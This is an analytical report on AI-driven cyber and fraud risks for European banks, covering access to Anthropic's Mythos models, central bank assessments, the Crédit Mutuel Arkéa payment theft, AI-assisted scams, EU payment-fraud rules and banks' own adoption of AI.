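ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). A newer version, Mythos 5.1, already existed by then, but Techzine reported that ENISA did not have it. The European Commission and ENISA are working on a secure platform for testing such models, due by the end of 2026. On 6 October Anthropic expanded a programme that lets security teams apply to use its most capable models, including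 Mythos 5.1, with fewer restrictions. European banks' access now depends partly on whether their teams qualify.

The delay probably harmed European banks less than these dates suggest. Most of the common software they use comes from companies that could search it for flaws themselves, and several of those companies were in Project Glasswing from the start. Banks could also search their own programs with ordinary models. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CERT-EU had built a testing system from publicly available models, and it consistently found real, exploitable flaws in the kinds of applications organisations use every day.

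If Epoch AI is right about Mythos's strengths, banks without the model mainly lacked help in sorting real and serious flaws from the rest. That help would still be valuable to a bank with a long list of possible flaws and few people to check them. It would matter most for programs the bank wrote itself, because no outside company is responsible for correcting those.

### How central banks judge the balance

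Sándor Gardó, Benjamin Klaus, Guido Pistorius and Jonas Wendelborn argued in *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), which the ECB published on 16 November, that AI could leave defenders at a disadvantage, at least in the near term. Cheap AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, make attacks faster and let less skilled people attempt them. Defenders have to pay for the most advanced models and comply with rules on their use, and regulation slows their decisions, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). The economists added that unequal access to models and dependence on a few outside providers put even well-defended banks at risk.

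Attackers and banks can both buy cheap models, but they need different things from them. An attacker can choose the easiest target and stop after finding one usable flaw, so a cheap model may be good enough. A bank has to find whatever its best-equipped attacker might find, which can require the most expensive model. However, the economists noted that cheap models are well suited to large volumes of simpler work. Routine checks of all a bank's software fit that description, so falling prices should help banks too.

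The ECB's comparison of models suggests that restricting access only delays others from getting similar capabilities. Chinese models matched Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests four months after its April release, but only the most advanced models could still handle the harder ones. Many Chinese models cost much less than American ones, and users can often download and modify them. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months.

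Uren had already argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in downloadable models made the debate over Mythos pointless. That argument goes too far if a delay of several months lets software makers fix the worst flaws in their products, but the progress is a good reason for banks not to count on a longer delay.

The ECB's evidence on actual attacks is weaker than its evidence on models. It comes from a database of publicly reported attacks that have a political dimension or involve critical infrastructure. The database omits many ransomware attacks carried out for money. Its inclusion rules became broader in February 2023, which may partly explain why the number of recorded attacks rose afterwards. The analysis gives good reasons to expect more attacks on banks, but it does not show that AI has already caused an increase.

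On the day the ECB published it, the bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, told a conference in Frankfurt that rapid progress in AI models' cyber capabilities carried systemic risks, according to Trend's *EZB-Vize warnt vor wachsenden Cyberrisiken durch KI* (2026). The ESRB had gone further in July, predicting a "decisive short to medium-term advantage" for attackers, although it thought the models would probably help defenders more in the long run.

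*Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026), part of the Spanish central bank's spring report, was more cautious. It considered the balance between attack and defence uncertain. It also pointed out that the only information about Mythos at the time came from Anthropic, which might have been promoting its product. AISI's tests and Epoch AI's review have since answered much of that objection.

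Its other reason for caution still holds. To threaten the whole financial system, attackers would have to mount severe, prolonged attacks on many banks at once, or on a provider that many banks use. A break-in at one bank is unlikely to do that, however expensive it is for the bank. The Banco de España found no evidence of an immediate systemic threat from these models, but it thought banks had only a limited time to prepare and companies outside the United States needed access to Project Glasswing or something like it.

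### Whether banks can use the tools first

One reason for optimism is that banks and software makers have an advantage over attackers. They can search all of their own code before anyone else sees it and correct each flaw permanently. CERT-EU attributes the current surge in discoveries to software makers spending too little on security for decades. If CERT-EU is right, the supply of old flaws should shrink as makers correct them, and new software should reach banks with fewer flaws.

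There is some evidence that this can work. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. Companies also used one of Anthropic's publicly available models to correct more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. They could work faster than open-source volunteers because they didn't have to report each flaw to someone else and wait.

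Banks are in a weaker position than Mozilla. Some of their systems are decades old, and their designers often paid little attention to security. If the maker no longer supports such a system, it will not fix the flaws that are found. The bank can restrict access to the system, watch it closely or replace it, but replacing the programs that hold customers' accounts is slow and risky. A model can help rewrite old code, but the bank still has to make sure the new version works.

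Slow patching is the more general problem. The ESRB thought the newest models could cut the time available for repairs from weeks to hours. Few banks could safely test and install every correction at that speed. A bank that rushes to patch everything at once may cause an outage itself. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world.

Banks can shorten their own testing, but they also have to wait for their suppliers to produce patches. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports a call in early December for European authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies and to develop "quick and dirty" answers.

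Most banks also don't seem to be starting from a strong position, judging by the poor scores Walker reported from the ECB's latest review. A better tool for finding flaws won't help a bank much if it already has a long list of known flaws it hasn't fixed.

The difficulty is greatest for small banks, because some costs of defence are fixed. If a minimum security team and its tools cost €2 million a year, that would be 2% of annual spending for a bank that spends €100 million, but 0.02% for one that spends €10 billion. The ESRB also expected smaller or less well-equipped institutions to have trouble recruiting specialists, and suggested that financial firms could extend their existing joint security projects to cover the new models. A small bank that rents its main systems can leave much of the patching to the supplier, but must then wait for the supplier to do it.

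## The theft from Crédit Mutuel Arkéa

On 4 November 2026, two weeks before the EBA's warning, the French cooperative banking group Crédit Mutuel Arkéa confirmed that attackers had broken into its systems and made fraudulent payments. It put the loss at about €100 million. Arkéa is based near Brest, in Brittany, and includes the online bank Fortuneo and the regional banks Crédit Mutuel de Bretagne and Crédit Mutuel du Sud-Ouest. Le Monde Informatique's *Crédit Mutuel Arkéa victime d'un piratage de 118 M€* (2026) notes that the group is separate from Crédit Mutuel Alliance Fédérale.

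AFP mentioned the theft in its story on the EBA's warning, so some readers will have assumed it was an AI-assisted attack. Arkéa's chairman believes it was, but the bank had published no evidence of this by mid-November.

### How the attackers moved the money

Most of the public account comes from chairman Julien Carmona's interview with AFP, reported in MoneyVox's *Crédit Mutuel Arkéa* (2026). On 27 October the bank saw signs that intruders had entered the systems of one of its service providers. It immediately disconnected its systems from the provider's, and it told the authorities. According to Carmona, nothing at that point suggested that the intruders had taken anything they could use to enter the bank's own systems.

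The payments began on Sunday 1 November, a public holiday in France. The attackers had created false Fortuneo IBANs, the international account numbers that banks use for transfers. They used these to trigger payment orders from Arkéa's own account, which holds the bank's money rather than its customers'. The payments were instant transfers, which arrive within ten seconds at any hour of any day. Carmona said the attackers had done everything they could to make the transfers look legitimate to the bank's controls.

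The money went first to genuine accounts that the fraudsters had opened at other European banks. Carmona took these accounts as a sign of long preparation. The money then went to cryptocurrency platforms, where the attackers could convert it and make it harder to trace.

ZachXBT, a pseudonymous American investigator who traces cryptocurrency, gave the first public sign of the theft on Monday 2 November, when he wrote on Telegram that an unnamed "European Union entity" had lost more than $106 million. He reported over $27 million in further withdrawals the next day and named Arkéa that night, according to Journal du Net's *Crédit Mutuel Arkéa reconnaît avoir subi une attaque informatique* (2026).

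Shaw (2026) reported in *Julien Carmona Says Bank Cyber Attack Drained €100 Million* that Arkéa discovered the scale of the fraud on the morning of Tuesday 3 November. The bank then blocked outside access to its systems, disconnected from the interbank payment system, deleted the fake accounts and changed its credentials.

Customers mainly faced delays, because the bank temporarily suspended certain transactions to prevent further fraud. Some services, including some transfers, were still unavailable on the afternoon of 4 November. Arkéa said that customers would lose no money, according to Euronews' *French bank Arkéa reports cyberattack, says customers face no loss* (2026). It also said that the attackers had not reached customer accounts or Fortuneo's systems.

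French media had reported that the attackers got in through Fortuneo. Martin (2026) reports in *French bank confirms cyber heist* that the bank disputed this and said the attackers had gone through a service provider's platform. The false Fortuneo account numbers may explain the confusion.

The bank also said its security systems had identified the suspicious activity "very quickly", which is hard to reconcile with the dates. The transfers began on Sunday, and the bank did not grasp their scale until Tuesday morning, after ZachXBT had published a figure of $106 million. The bank's systems may have flagged some payments earlier, but two days is a long delay when each payment takes seconds.

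The sequence also suggests that the attackers had copied passwords or access keys from the provider, although the bank has not confirmed this. Cutting a connection does not stop someone who has a working key and can use it by another route. If that happened, the bank might have prevented the theft by acting on 27 October, five days before the first transfer, to replace every credential the provider could have held. Arkéa said that the attack did not result from human error.

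The largest unanswered question is how attackers with access to the bank's systems were able to send €100 million. Payment software normally checks who is giving an order and may require a second person to approve it. Arkéa has not explained how the attackers satisfied or avoided these checks.

### How much they took

The press has used several figures for the theft, but they seem to go back to just two estimates.

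| Figure | Who gave it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About €100 million | Arkéa, 4 November, and Carmona, 12 November | The bank's provisional estimate |
| More than $133 million, or about €118 million | ZachXBT, 3 November | Withdrawals from crypto exchange accounts and laundering transactions |
| $112 million | AFP, 4 November | Apparently the bank's estimate in dollars |
| More than $109 million | AFP, 19 November | Probably the bank's estimate in dollars |

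If $133 million equals €118 million, one euro is worth about $1.13, and the bank's €100 million is about $113 million. That is almost exactly the dollar figure in Gulf News' *French bank says cyberattack stole around $100m* (2026), which carried AFP's English report. AFP's later figure is about 3% lower, which could be due to a change in the exchange rate or to rounding, since AFP wrote "nearly" €100 million in its French headline.

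The €18 million difference between the bank's figure and ZachXBT's is harder to explain. The bank knows what left its account, while ZachXBT worked backwards from the money that reached crypto exchanges, so his total would omit any that didn't. He could also have counted some money twice as it moved between accounts, or included money from another crime. The bank's figure is round and provisional, and may leave out payments that other banks stopped.

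Arkéa did not confirm ZachXBT's figure but said it could "validate the order of magnitude". Musset (2026) reported in *Cyberattaque au Crédit Mutuel Arkéa* that the group accepted the sum could reach €118 million. A week later Carmona still gave a figure of around €100 million, which is probably the better figure for the bank's loss until it publishes a final one.

On 4 November, Arkéa said that some of the converted assets were frozen and that it was trying to recover the rest. The exchanges Kraken and Crypto.com reportedly restricted accounts linked to the suspicious movements, though Le Monde Informatique saw no sign that attackers had broken into the exchanges. A freeze stops the thieves from moving the assets, but the bank still has to establish its claim before an exchange will return them. Arkéa did not say in early November how much had been frozen or recovered.

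Even without any recovery, the theft does not threaten the bank's survival. Carmona compared the loss to 1% of the group's own funds, or one quarter's results. The second comparison is easy to check, because Crédit Mutuel Arkéa's *FY 2025 annual results* (2026) gives a net profit of €450 million for the year:

€450 million ÷ 4 = €112.5 million

### Whether the attackers used AI

Carmona, the bank's chairman, called the attack "unprecedented in terms of sophistication" and said that advanced AI had "very probably" helped the attackers. Both statements are his opinion, and when Shaw wrote on 16 November, the bank had given no evidence that the attackers used AI and no group had claimed responsibility. Press accounts up to that date name no prosecutor, police investigator or supervisor who said that AI was involved.

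Carmona's opinion deserves some weight, since he had presumably heard from the people examining the bank's systems. But he also had a reason to stress how advanced the attackers were, because a bank looks less careless if it loses €100 million to an unprecedented attack than to ordinary criminals.

All the steps that Arkéa has described could have happened without AI. Creating a valid IBAN, for example, takes only arithmetic. The number contains two check digits, and it passes the test if moving its first four characters to the end, replacing each letter with a number and dividing by 97 leaves a remainder of 1. The hard part was getting Arkéa's systems to act on orders from accounts that should not have existed. An AI model could have helped the attackers understand the payment software or find a flaw in it, but so could an insider or weeks of undetected observation from inside the provider's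 systems.

Criminals carried out a very similar theft ten years earlier. In February 2016, attackers sent false payment orders from the account that Bangladesh's central bank held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They timed the orders for a weekend and had the money sent to accounts in the Philippines that accomplices had opened months before. They stole $81 million and laundered much of it through casinos. Today's AI models did not exist then, so the size and careful preparation of the Arkéa theft are not good evidence that the thieves used AI.

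Carmona also said that Arkéa was the first French bank to suffer a successful attack of this kind, and that he believed it was the first in Europe. The European claim is doubtful, because in 2019 hackers transferred about €13 million out of Bank of Valletta in Malta, although the bank stopped or recovered much of the money.

French authorities opened an investigation, according to Boursorama's *Crédit Mutuel Arkéa* (2026), and the bank said it was working with judicial and police authorities to establish the origin and method of the attack. Investigators may find malicious code that the attackers left behind, or commands that came too fast for a person to have typed them. Either could suggest that the attackers used AI, but ordinary automated tools also work quickly. Records from the company that runs an AI model would be stronger evidence. If the attackers ran a downloadable model on their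 own computers, no such records would exist, and investigators might never be able to determine whether AI was used.

Arkéa's final incident report to its supervisors under DORA would be due in early December. Such reports are normally confidential, so the supervisors should learn more than the public does.

AFP had good reason to mention the theft alongside the EBA's warning. The theft was recent and very large, and it involved a cyberattack, a fraud and an outside provider, all of which worried the EBA. But the EBA had already given much the same warning in June, nearly five months before the theft, so the warning does not depend on this case. It also contains no information about how the attackers worked. A reader who sees the two together can easily reason in a circle, taking the theft as proof that AI is making banks less safe and the EBA's concern as proof that the attackers used AI.

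Even a firm finding that the attackers used AI would not show how much it helped them. Criminals now use AI for many ordinary tasks, such as translating messages and writing short programs. If Arkéa's attackers used it only for such tasks, the theft would reveal little about the flaw-finding models that worry the EBA most. A finding that a model had discovered the way into the payment system would be much more serious.

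### An intrusion and a fraud in one event

The theft is a clear example of operational risk, whatever part AI played. Statistics often count cyberattacks and fraud separately, but here the attackers broke in to commit fraud. Banks often divide the work similarly, with one team watching for intruders and another for suspicious payments. The intrusion at the provider gave Arkéa five days' notice, but only if someone treated it as a reason to watch outgoing payments more closely, and it is not clear whether anyone did.

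Controls against payment fraud also tend to check for problems on the customer's side, such as a stolen password or an unusual recipient. An order from the bank's own account may seem more trustworthy. The false Fortuneo IBANs may also have helped by making the payments look like ordinary transfers by the online bank's customers.

Instant payments then made the fraud harder to stop. Since October 2025, EU law has required euro area banks that offer traditional transfers to let customers send instant ones too. Carmona said that instant transfers undergo fewer checks than traditional ones. A bank has ten seconds to complete an instant payment, so it has to rely on automatic checks because there is no time to phone and ask whether the order is genuine. A traditional transfer ordered on a Sunday would have waited until Monday, when the bank would have had more staff working and some time to cancel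 it.

Once an instant transfer has arrived, the sending bank can only ask for the money back, which is of little use if the recipient has already moved it to a crypto exchange. Checking that the recipient's name matches the account would not have helped much either, because the fraudsters had opened the accounts themselves and could supply the right names.

The bank bore the loss because the money came from its own account. This makes the case simpler than a scam in which a customer sends the money, where the customer and the bank may disagree about who should pay. Arkéa is a cooperative owned by its members, many of whom are also customers. They lose nothing from their accounts, but the theft reduces the profit the bank can keep or invest.

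The €100 million is about a seventh of the total that banks in the EBA's sample lost to ICT events in 2025. The EU formula does not include past losses, so the theft will not raise Arkéa's standard capital requirement.

A daily limit on the total that can leave an account is one of the few controls that work even when every payment looks genuine. For example, a hypothetical limit of €10 million a day on instant payments from Arkéa's own account would have capped the loss between Sunday and Tuesday at €30 million. Such a limit also stops legitimate payments on a busy day unless someone on duty can raise it, including on a public holiday. Attackers who have studied the bank for weeks will try to imitate that person.

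## AI-assisted fraud against bank customers

The thieves who stole from Crédit Mutuel Arkéa first had to break into the bank's systems. Criminals who target customers can often avoid this by persuading them to send the money themselves. The customer logs in and confirms the payment with their own password and phone, and the bank's systems work as designed. EU law calls this an authorised payment. In an unauthorised payment, the criminal gives the order, perhaps with a stolen card number or login details that the customer typed into a fake website.

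The EBA's view that AI amplifies this kind of deception is plausible because AI tools are so well suited to it, but the effect is hard to measure.

### What AI adds to an old crime

AI reduces the time and skill needed for fraud. A language model can write a faultless message in Finnish or Hungarian for someone who speaks neither, so bad grammar no longer gives a fraud away. Speakers of less common languages lose some of their protection as a result. Other tools imitate a particular person's voice or produce a convincing invoice, payslip or identity document. Forged documents can also help criminals open accounts to receive stolen money.

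The larger change may be that one fraudster can deceive more people at once. Investment and romance scams can take weeks of messages before the victim pays. Suppose a fraudster can keep 20 conversations going and one target in 100 eventually pays. Most batches of 20 would produce no victims. With software that keeps 2,000 conversations going at the same success rate, the fraudster would have about 20 victims.

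Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2012 that implausible scam emails made economic sense because only the most gullible people replied, so the fraudster wasted no time on anyone else. If AI makes conversations almost effortless, fraudsters can also approach more careful people, with more believable stories.

INTERPOL (2026), the international police organisation, went further in its March threat assessment, writing that AI agents can plan and carry out complete fraud campaigns on their own. This describes what the technology can do, not how many criminals use it that way.

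AI helps less with collecting the money, because the fraudster still needs bank accounts in somebody's name and has to empty them before a bank freezes them.

### A call from the defence minister

In early February 2025, callers posing as Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, or as members of his staff phoned several of the country's best-known business people. They said the government urgently needed money to free Italian journalists held in the Middle East, and that the Bank of Italy would repay them. The story was plausible because Iran had released an Italian journalist the month before. Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million. Italian police soon traced the money to an account in the Netherlands and froze it.

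The press reported that the callers had used AI to clone Crosetto's voice. The public evidence for this seems to have been mainly that the voice sounded convincing, which is a reasonable ground for suspicion but doesn't rule out a good impressionist.

Fraudsters had succeeded with almost the same story before such tools were common. Between 2015 and 2017, a group posing as France's defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, asked wealthy people for money to free hostages and took about €55 million. One of them wore a silicone mask on video calls. The Italian fraud was therefore possible without AI, although AI may have made it cheaper and opened it to people without acting skills.

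Moratti's case is also typical in that the bank's security made little difference, because he was the genuine customer and wanted to pay. The speed of the freeze limited the damage, but victims of smaller frauds may struggle to get a freeze as quickly.

### What the payment statistics count

Payment fraud in the EEA rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to the latest joint report by the EBA (2025) and the ECB. The Paypers' *EBA and ECB report flags stable fraud rates but rising losses* gives the 2022 total as €3.4 billion, so the increase the year before was much smaller. A&O Shearman's *EBA and ECB joint report on payment fraud* (2025) attributes €2.2 billion of the 2024 total to credit transfers.

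The two authorities described the fraud rate as stable at around 0.002% of the value of all payments, or €2 in every €100,000. This figure has only one significant digit, so fraud could have risen substantially without changing it. If the total value of payments had not grown, a 20% rise in fraud could have taken the rate from 0.0017% to 0.0020%, and both round to 0.002%. The rate is also a poor measure of the risk to an ordinary customer. Fraud of €4.2 billion at that rate implies total payments of about €210 trillion, much of which is presumably large transfers between companies.

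Payment providers supply these data every six months. The data cover only payments that went through, so they omit attempts that the bank blocked. They also omit scams that customers never reported. The returns separate payments ordered by a criminal from those in which a criminal manipulated the payer, but they do not record whether the criminal used AI. The EBA and the ECB could therefore find that manipulation of payers was rising, but could not say how much of the rise was due to AI.

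The joint figures also end in December 2024, but Irish data for 2025 suggest further growth. Providers resident in Ireland identified €179 million of fraudulent payments, up 27%, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026). Customers bore €84 million of the €112.7 million in losses, or about three-quarters. If other countries are similar, most of the cost of payment fraud does not appear in the operational losses that banks report to the EBA.

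### Counting the frauds that used AI

The City of London Police, which leads the police response to fraud in the UK, does count cases linked to AI. Victims identified AI as a factor in 193 reports in 2024–25 and in 956 in 2025–26, an increase of 395%. Their reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. The average loss therefore rose as well:

2024–25: £1.2 million ÷ 193 ≈ £6,200

2025–26: £9.6 million ÷ 956 ≈ £10,000

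The AI-linked numbers are still tiny compared with fraud as a whole. City of London Police received 34,673 reports of investment fraud alone in calendar year 2025, with losses of £879.8 million, according to its *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026). The AI-linked losses equal about 1% of those losses.

The true number of AI-assisted frauds is almost certainly much higher than 956, because victims can only report AI use that they recognise. They may notice a cloned voice or a fake celebrity video, especially once the real person denies having made it, but they can hardly tell that a model wrote or translated an ordinary text message, which is probably a much more common use. The count can also include frauds that didn't involve AI, since a victim may prefer to blame AI for a person's convincing lie.

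Growing awareness alone could explain the whole increase. Suppose criminals used AI in 20,000 reported frauds each year, and the share of victims who recognised it rose from 1% to 5%. The police would have counted 200 cases in the first year and 1,000 in the second. A new reporting service also replaced the old one in December 2025, partway through the second year, which may have affected what people reported. A real increase is still likely because the tools became much better and cheaper, but the fivefold rise is a poor measure of its size.

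INTERPOL's best-known figure is that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. It may come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, which had published the same ratio two months earlier. Chainalysis compared scam operations that had sent cryptocurrency to sellers of AI tools with operations that had not. Operations in the first group took about $3.2 million on average, and those in the second about $719,000.

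If that is the source, the figure measures revenue from cryptocurrency scams rather than profit from fraud in general. It also doesn't show that adopting AI would make a given fraudster earn 4.5 times as much. Large, well-organised gangs would earn more than small ones even without AI, and they are more likely to buy new tools.

INTERPOL also cited an estimate of $442 billion in worldwide fraud losses in 2025 and warned that many victims never report fraud, according to Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*. The estimate, which INTERPOL attributed to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance after a summit on fraud, covers all kinds of scams, with or without AI.

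### Safeguards before the money leaves

Under EU law, a customer normally has to confirm an online payment with two independent proofs of identity, a requirement called strong customer authentication. The proofs can be something the customer knows, such as a password, something they have, such as a phone, or a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. The confirmation applies only to one amount and payee, so a thief cannot reuse it for another payment. The EBA and the ECB found that strong customer authentication still works against the frauds it was meant to stop, especially with cards. It offers little protection when a fraudster tricks the real customer into paying.

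Since October 2025, euro area banks have also had to check that the payee's name matches the account number before a customer sends a transfer in euros. In Portugal, the central bank's service ran this check on 404 million payments in its first year, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The check should expose a fraudster who claims to be a well-known company but gives the number of a private account. It fails if the fraudster gives an accomplice's real name and an excuse for using that name, or tells the victim to expect a warning and ignore it.

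The EU has nearly finished a new Payment Services Regulation, which would extend the name check to all credit transfers. When the European Parliament announced the political agreement in November 2025, in *Payment services deal*, it said banks would have to refuse a payment if the details did not match. However, the final compromise text, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April, still lets a customer go ahead after a warning.

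The regulation would also give victims time to think. Customers could set their own payment limits, and if they raised a limit remotely, the bank would by default wait four hours before applying the change. A fraudster would have to keep up the deception during the wait, while the victim might talk to a relative or call the bank. The same delay would apply when someone activates the bank's app on another device. But the limits would only help customers who set them low enough, and customers may switch off the delay in advance because they find it annoying.

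### AI-based detection and false alarms

Banks also monitor payments for signs of fraud, increasingly with AI. A bank can train a model on past payments that it has labelled as genuine or fraudulent. The model gives each new payment a risk score, and the bank stops or questions any that score above a chosen threshold.

Authorised fraud is particularly hard to detect in this way, because the device, location and password are all the customer's own. The remaining clues include an unusual amount or a payee the customer has never paid before. The bank that receives the money may have better clues, such as a new account that receives large sums from strangers and is emptied immediately. Under the new regulation, both banks would have to monitor the payment before the money became available to the payee. Banks would also have to share data on people they had good reason to suspect of fraud.

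Even a very accurate model raises many false alarms, because fraud is so rare. As an illustration, take ten million payments and assume that 0.002% of them are fraudulent. (The EBA's figure is a share of value, and the share of payments will differ.) Suppose the model catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags only one genuine payment in 1,000:

Fraudulent payments: 10,000,000 × 0.00002 = 200

Frauds caught: 200 × 0.9 = 180

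False alarms: 9,999,800 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Share of alarms that are real: 180 ÷ 10,180 ≈ 1.8%

About 56 of every 57 alarms would be for genuine payments. If staff spent ten minutes on each alarm, checking them all would take about 1,700 hours. Catching every fraud instead of 90% would raise the share of alarms that are actual fraud only from about 1.8% to 2%. Cutting false alarms to one in 10,000 genuine payments would raise it to about 15%.

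A bank can also concentrate on payments where fraud is more common, such as large first payments to a new payee. But every such rule misses some frauds, and criminals can learn to stay below a threshold by asking for several smaller payments.

Banks don't stop every suspicious payment, because false alarms can harm customers. A wrongly blocked payment could be the deposit on a house. Banks can show a warning instead, but customers who see many needless warnings learn to click through them. The ten-second limit on instant payments makes it harder to choose between the two. Better models should reduce false alarms, but a fraudster who persuades the victim to behave normally removes some of the clues that any model depends on.

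### Who bears the loss

Under current EU law, the second Payment Services Directive of 2015 (PSD2), a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence (serious carelessness). If the customer authorised the payment, the bank generally owes nothing unless it made a mistake.

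The new regulation would replace these rules with the following:

| What happened | Current law | New regulation |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal paid with stolen credentials | Bank refunds, minus up to €50 | Much the same |
| A consumer paid someone who posed as their bank through its apparent phone number, email or website | Usually the customer bears the loss | Bank refunds |
| A customer paid someone who posed as a relative, an official or an adviser | Usually the customer bears the loss | Usually the customer bears the loss |
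| The bank failed to check the payee's name properly | Bank refunds, for euro transfers | Bank refunds, for all credit transfers |
| The bank cannot show that both banks monitored the payment | No specific right to a refund | Bank refunds |

The refund for bank impersonation is the most important change. The consumer would have to tell the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. The bank would then have 15 business days to pay or justify a refusal. It could refuse if the consumer had been grossly negligent, but it would have to prove the negligence and could not treat the consumer's silence as proof.

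Much will therefore depend on what counts as gross negligence, which courts interpret very differently across the EU. Under the April text, courts should consider how new and complex the fraud was, which should help customers deceived by a good AI imitation. But they should also consider whether the customer ignored a specific warning from the bank, and fraudsters often prepare victims to ignore such warnings. The Council and Parliament encouraged the EBA to issue guidelines on gross negligence, so it may have more influence here than over most individual banks.

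The refund right also covers only some AI-assisted impersonation. It depends on whether the fraudster used a channel attributed to the bank, such as its phone number or a copy of its website. A caller who imitates the customer's own adviser from an unknown mobile number might fall outside it, even if the voice is convincing. The call that Moratti received would also fall outside it, because the callers claimed to represent the government. Frauds that the refund right excludes are common. Portuguese police said in November that takeovers of WhatsApp accounts, which fraudsters use to ask the victim's family for money, had nearly tripled since September.

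The monitoring rule could cover some of these cases, because it applies no matter who the fraudster claimed to be. But it only requires the banks to have monitored the payment, so a bank that ran its checks and missed the signs of fraud would not owe a refund under this rule.

None of this was law in early December 2026. The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote was due on 14 December. According to The Portugal Brief, the main rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, and the wider name check after 27 months. Radiocor's *Ue* instead gave a range of 18 to 21 months after publication. If the regulation enters into force in early 2027, customers will probably not have most of the new rights until the second half of 2028.

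At that point, banks will bear some of the losses that customers bear now. Banks' operational losses from fraud could then rise even if criminals steal no more than before, so comparisons of the EBA's figures over time will have to account for this shift.

### What banks, consumers and platforms want

Banks argue that they are being asked to pay for crimes that begin elsewhere. Vixio's *Big Tech Pushes Back Against Brussels Fraud Liability Plans* reports that the European Banking Federation and other industry groups have pressed for other companies to share the liability. City AM's *AI drives surge in fraud as criminals turn to more sophisticated scams* reports that the British trade body UK Finance has asked the government to hold social media and telecoms companies to account, because most fraud starts on their services. A platform can remove a fraudulent advertisement before anyone responds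 to it, but a bank sees only the payment, often after weeks of deception.

The legislators wrote in the April text that a refund for every fraud would be disproportionately expensive for payment providers and might make customers less careful.

Consumer groups such as BEUC, which represents national consumer organisations in the EU, have argued for a wider right to refunds, including when the fraudster impersonates someone other than the bank. Greens/EFA, a political group in the European Parliament, made a similar case after the November 2025 agreement, complaining in *Win for consumers with new bank liability* that the Council's negotiators had refused to extend banks' liability to more sophisticated frauds. Banks can watch payments, delay them and share information about suspicious accounts, while a customer on the phone with a skilled fraudster can do very little. AI strengthens the case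 for wider refunds because customers who take ordinary care are less and less likely to spot a fake.

Britain offers an early test of whether refunds make customers careless. Since October 2024, its banks have had to refund most victims of authorised fraud up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. UK Finance counted fewer such cases in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, although losses were higher. The period is short and banks also improved their controls, but there was no obvious surge in carelessness.

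Online platforms object to paying for losses on transactions they do not control. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large technology companies, and the consultancy Copenhagen Economics argued that shared liability would undermine fraud prevention, according to Finextra's *MEP amendments to PSR APP fraud liability regime 'undermine effective fraud prevention'*. ECIPE's *Shared Liability*, a 2024 think tank brief, stressed that payment providers oversee and control the transactions. If banks could pass on the cost, they might have less reason to invest in their own checks.

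That objection is weaker against the version Parliament announced in November 2025 than it would be against a rule that made platforms pay for every scam they carried. Under Parliament's version, a platform would owe a bank money for a customer's refund only if someone had reported the fraudulent content to the platform and it had failed to remove it. Banks would still bear the cost of most refunds. Greens/EFA called this liability too narrow, and it would not cover losses that occur before anyone reports the content.

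It is also unclear how a bank would claim the money. The April text's articles on impersonation fraud, cooperation with platforms and financial advertising do not provide for such a payment. They require the largest platforms to set up channels to exchange information with banks and to check that advertisers of financial services are authorised. Telecoms and email providers must take measures against faked phone numbers and addresses.

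Platforms earn money from fraudulent advertisements until they remove them, which gives them some financial reason to be slow. Greens/EFA cited a Reuters finding that Meta had projected 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026). The EU's existing rules for online platforms may therefore affect such advertisements well before the payment rules apply.

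## Banks' own use of AI

Banks use AI for much more than stopping fraud, and their own systems can cause losses even if no criminal uses AI. A chatbot can give thousands of customers wrong information about a fee, or a coding tool can delete a database. In June, the EBA listed operational failures of this kind as a potential risk. How serious they could be depends mainly on what banks let the systems do.

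### From credit scores to agents

In September 2025, 92% of EU banks were deploying AI and the other 8% were testing or discussing it, according to the EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025).

That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because the EBA defines AI broadly. The EBA's *Special topic* on AI, based on a spring 2024 survey, included regression analysis and decision trees, which banks have used for decades. A credit-scoring model, for example, learns from past loans which kinds of borrower failed to repay, then scores each new applicant. It does one job, and the bank can later compare its scores with whether the borrowers repaid.

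General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can do many jobs, but they are harder to test. The same question can produce different answers, and it is often unclear why the model gave a particular one. In the Bank of England speech *Agents of change*, Breeden described a progression from systems that create content on request to agents that chain together actions by themselves.

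| Date | Banks | Kind of AI | Share using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Banks in the EBA's survey | General-purpose | About 40% |
| September 2025 | EU banks | Any | 92% |
| September 2025 | Banks in the EBA's survey | General-purpose or agents, in consumer-facing work | 55% |
| October 2026 | Significant euro area banks | Generative | Nearly 90% |

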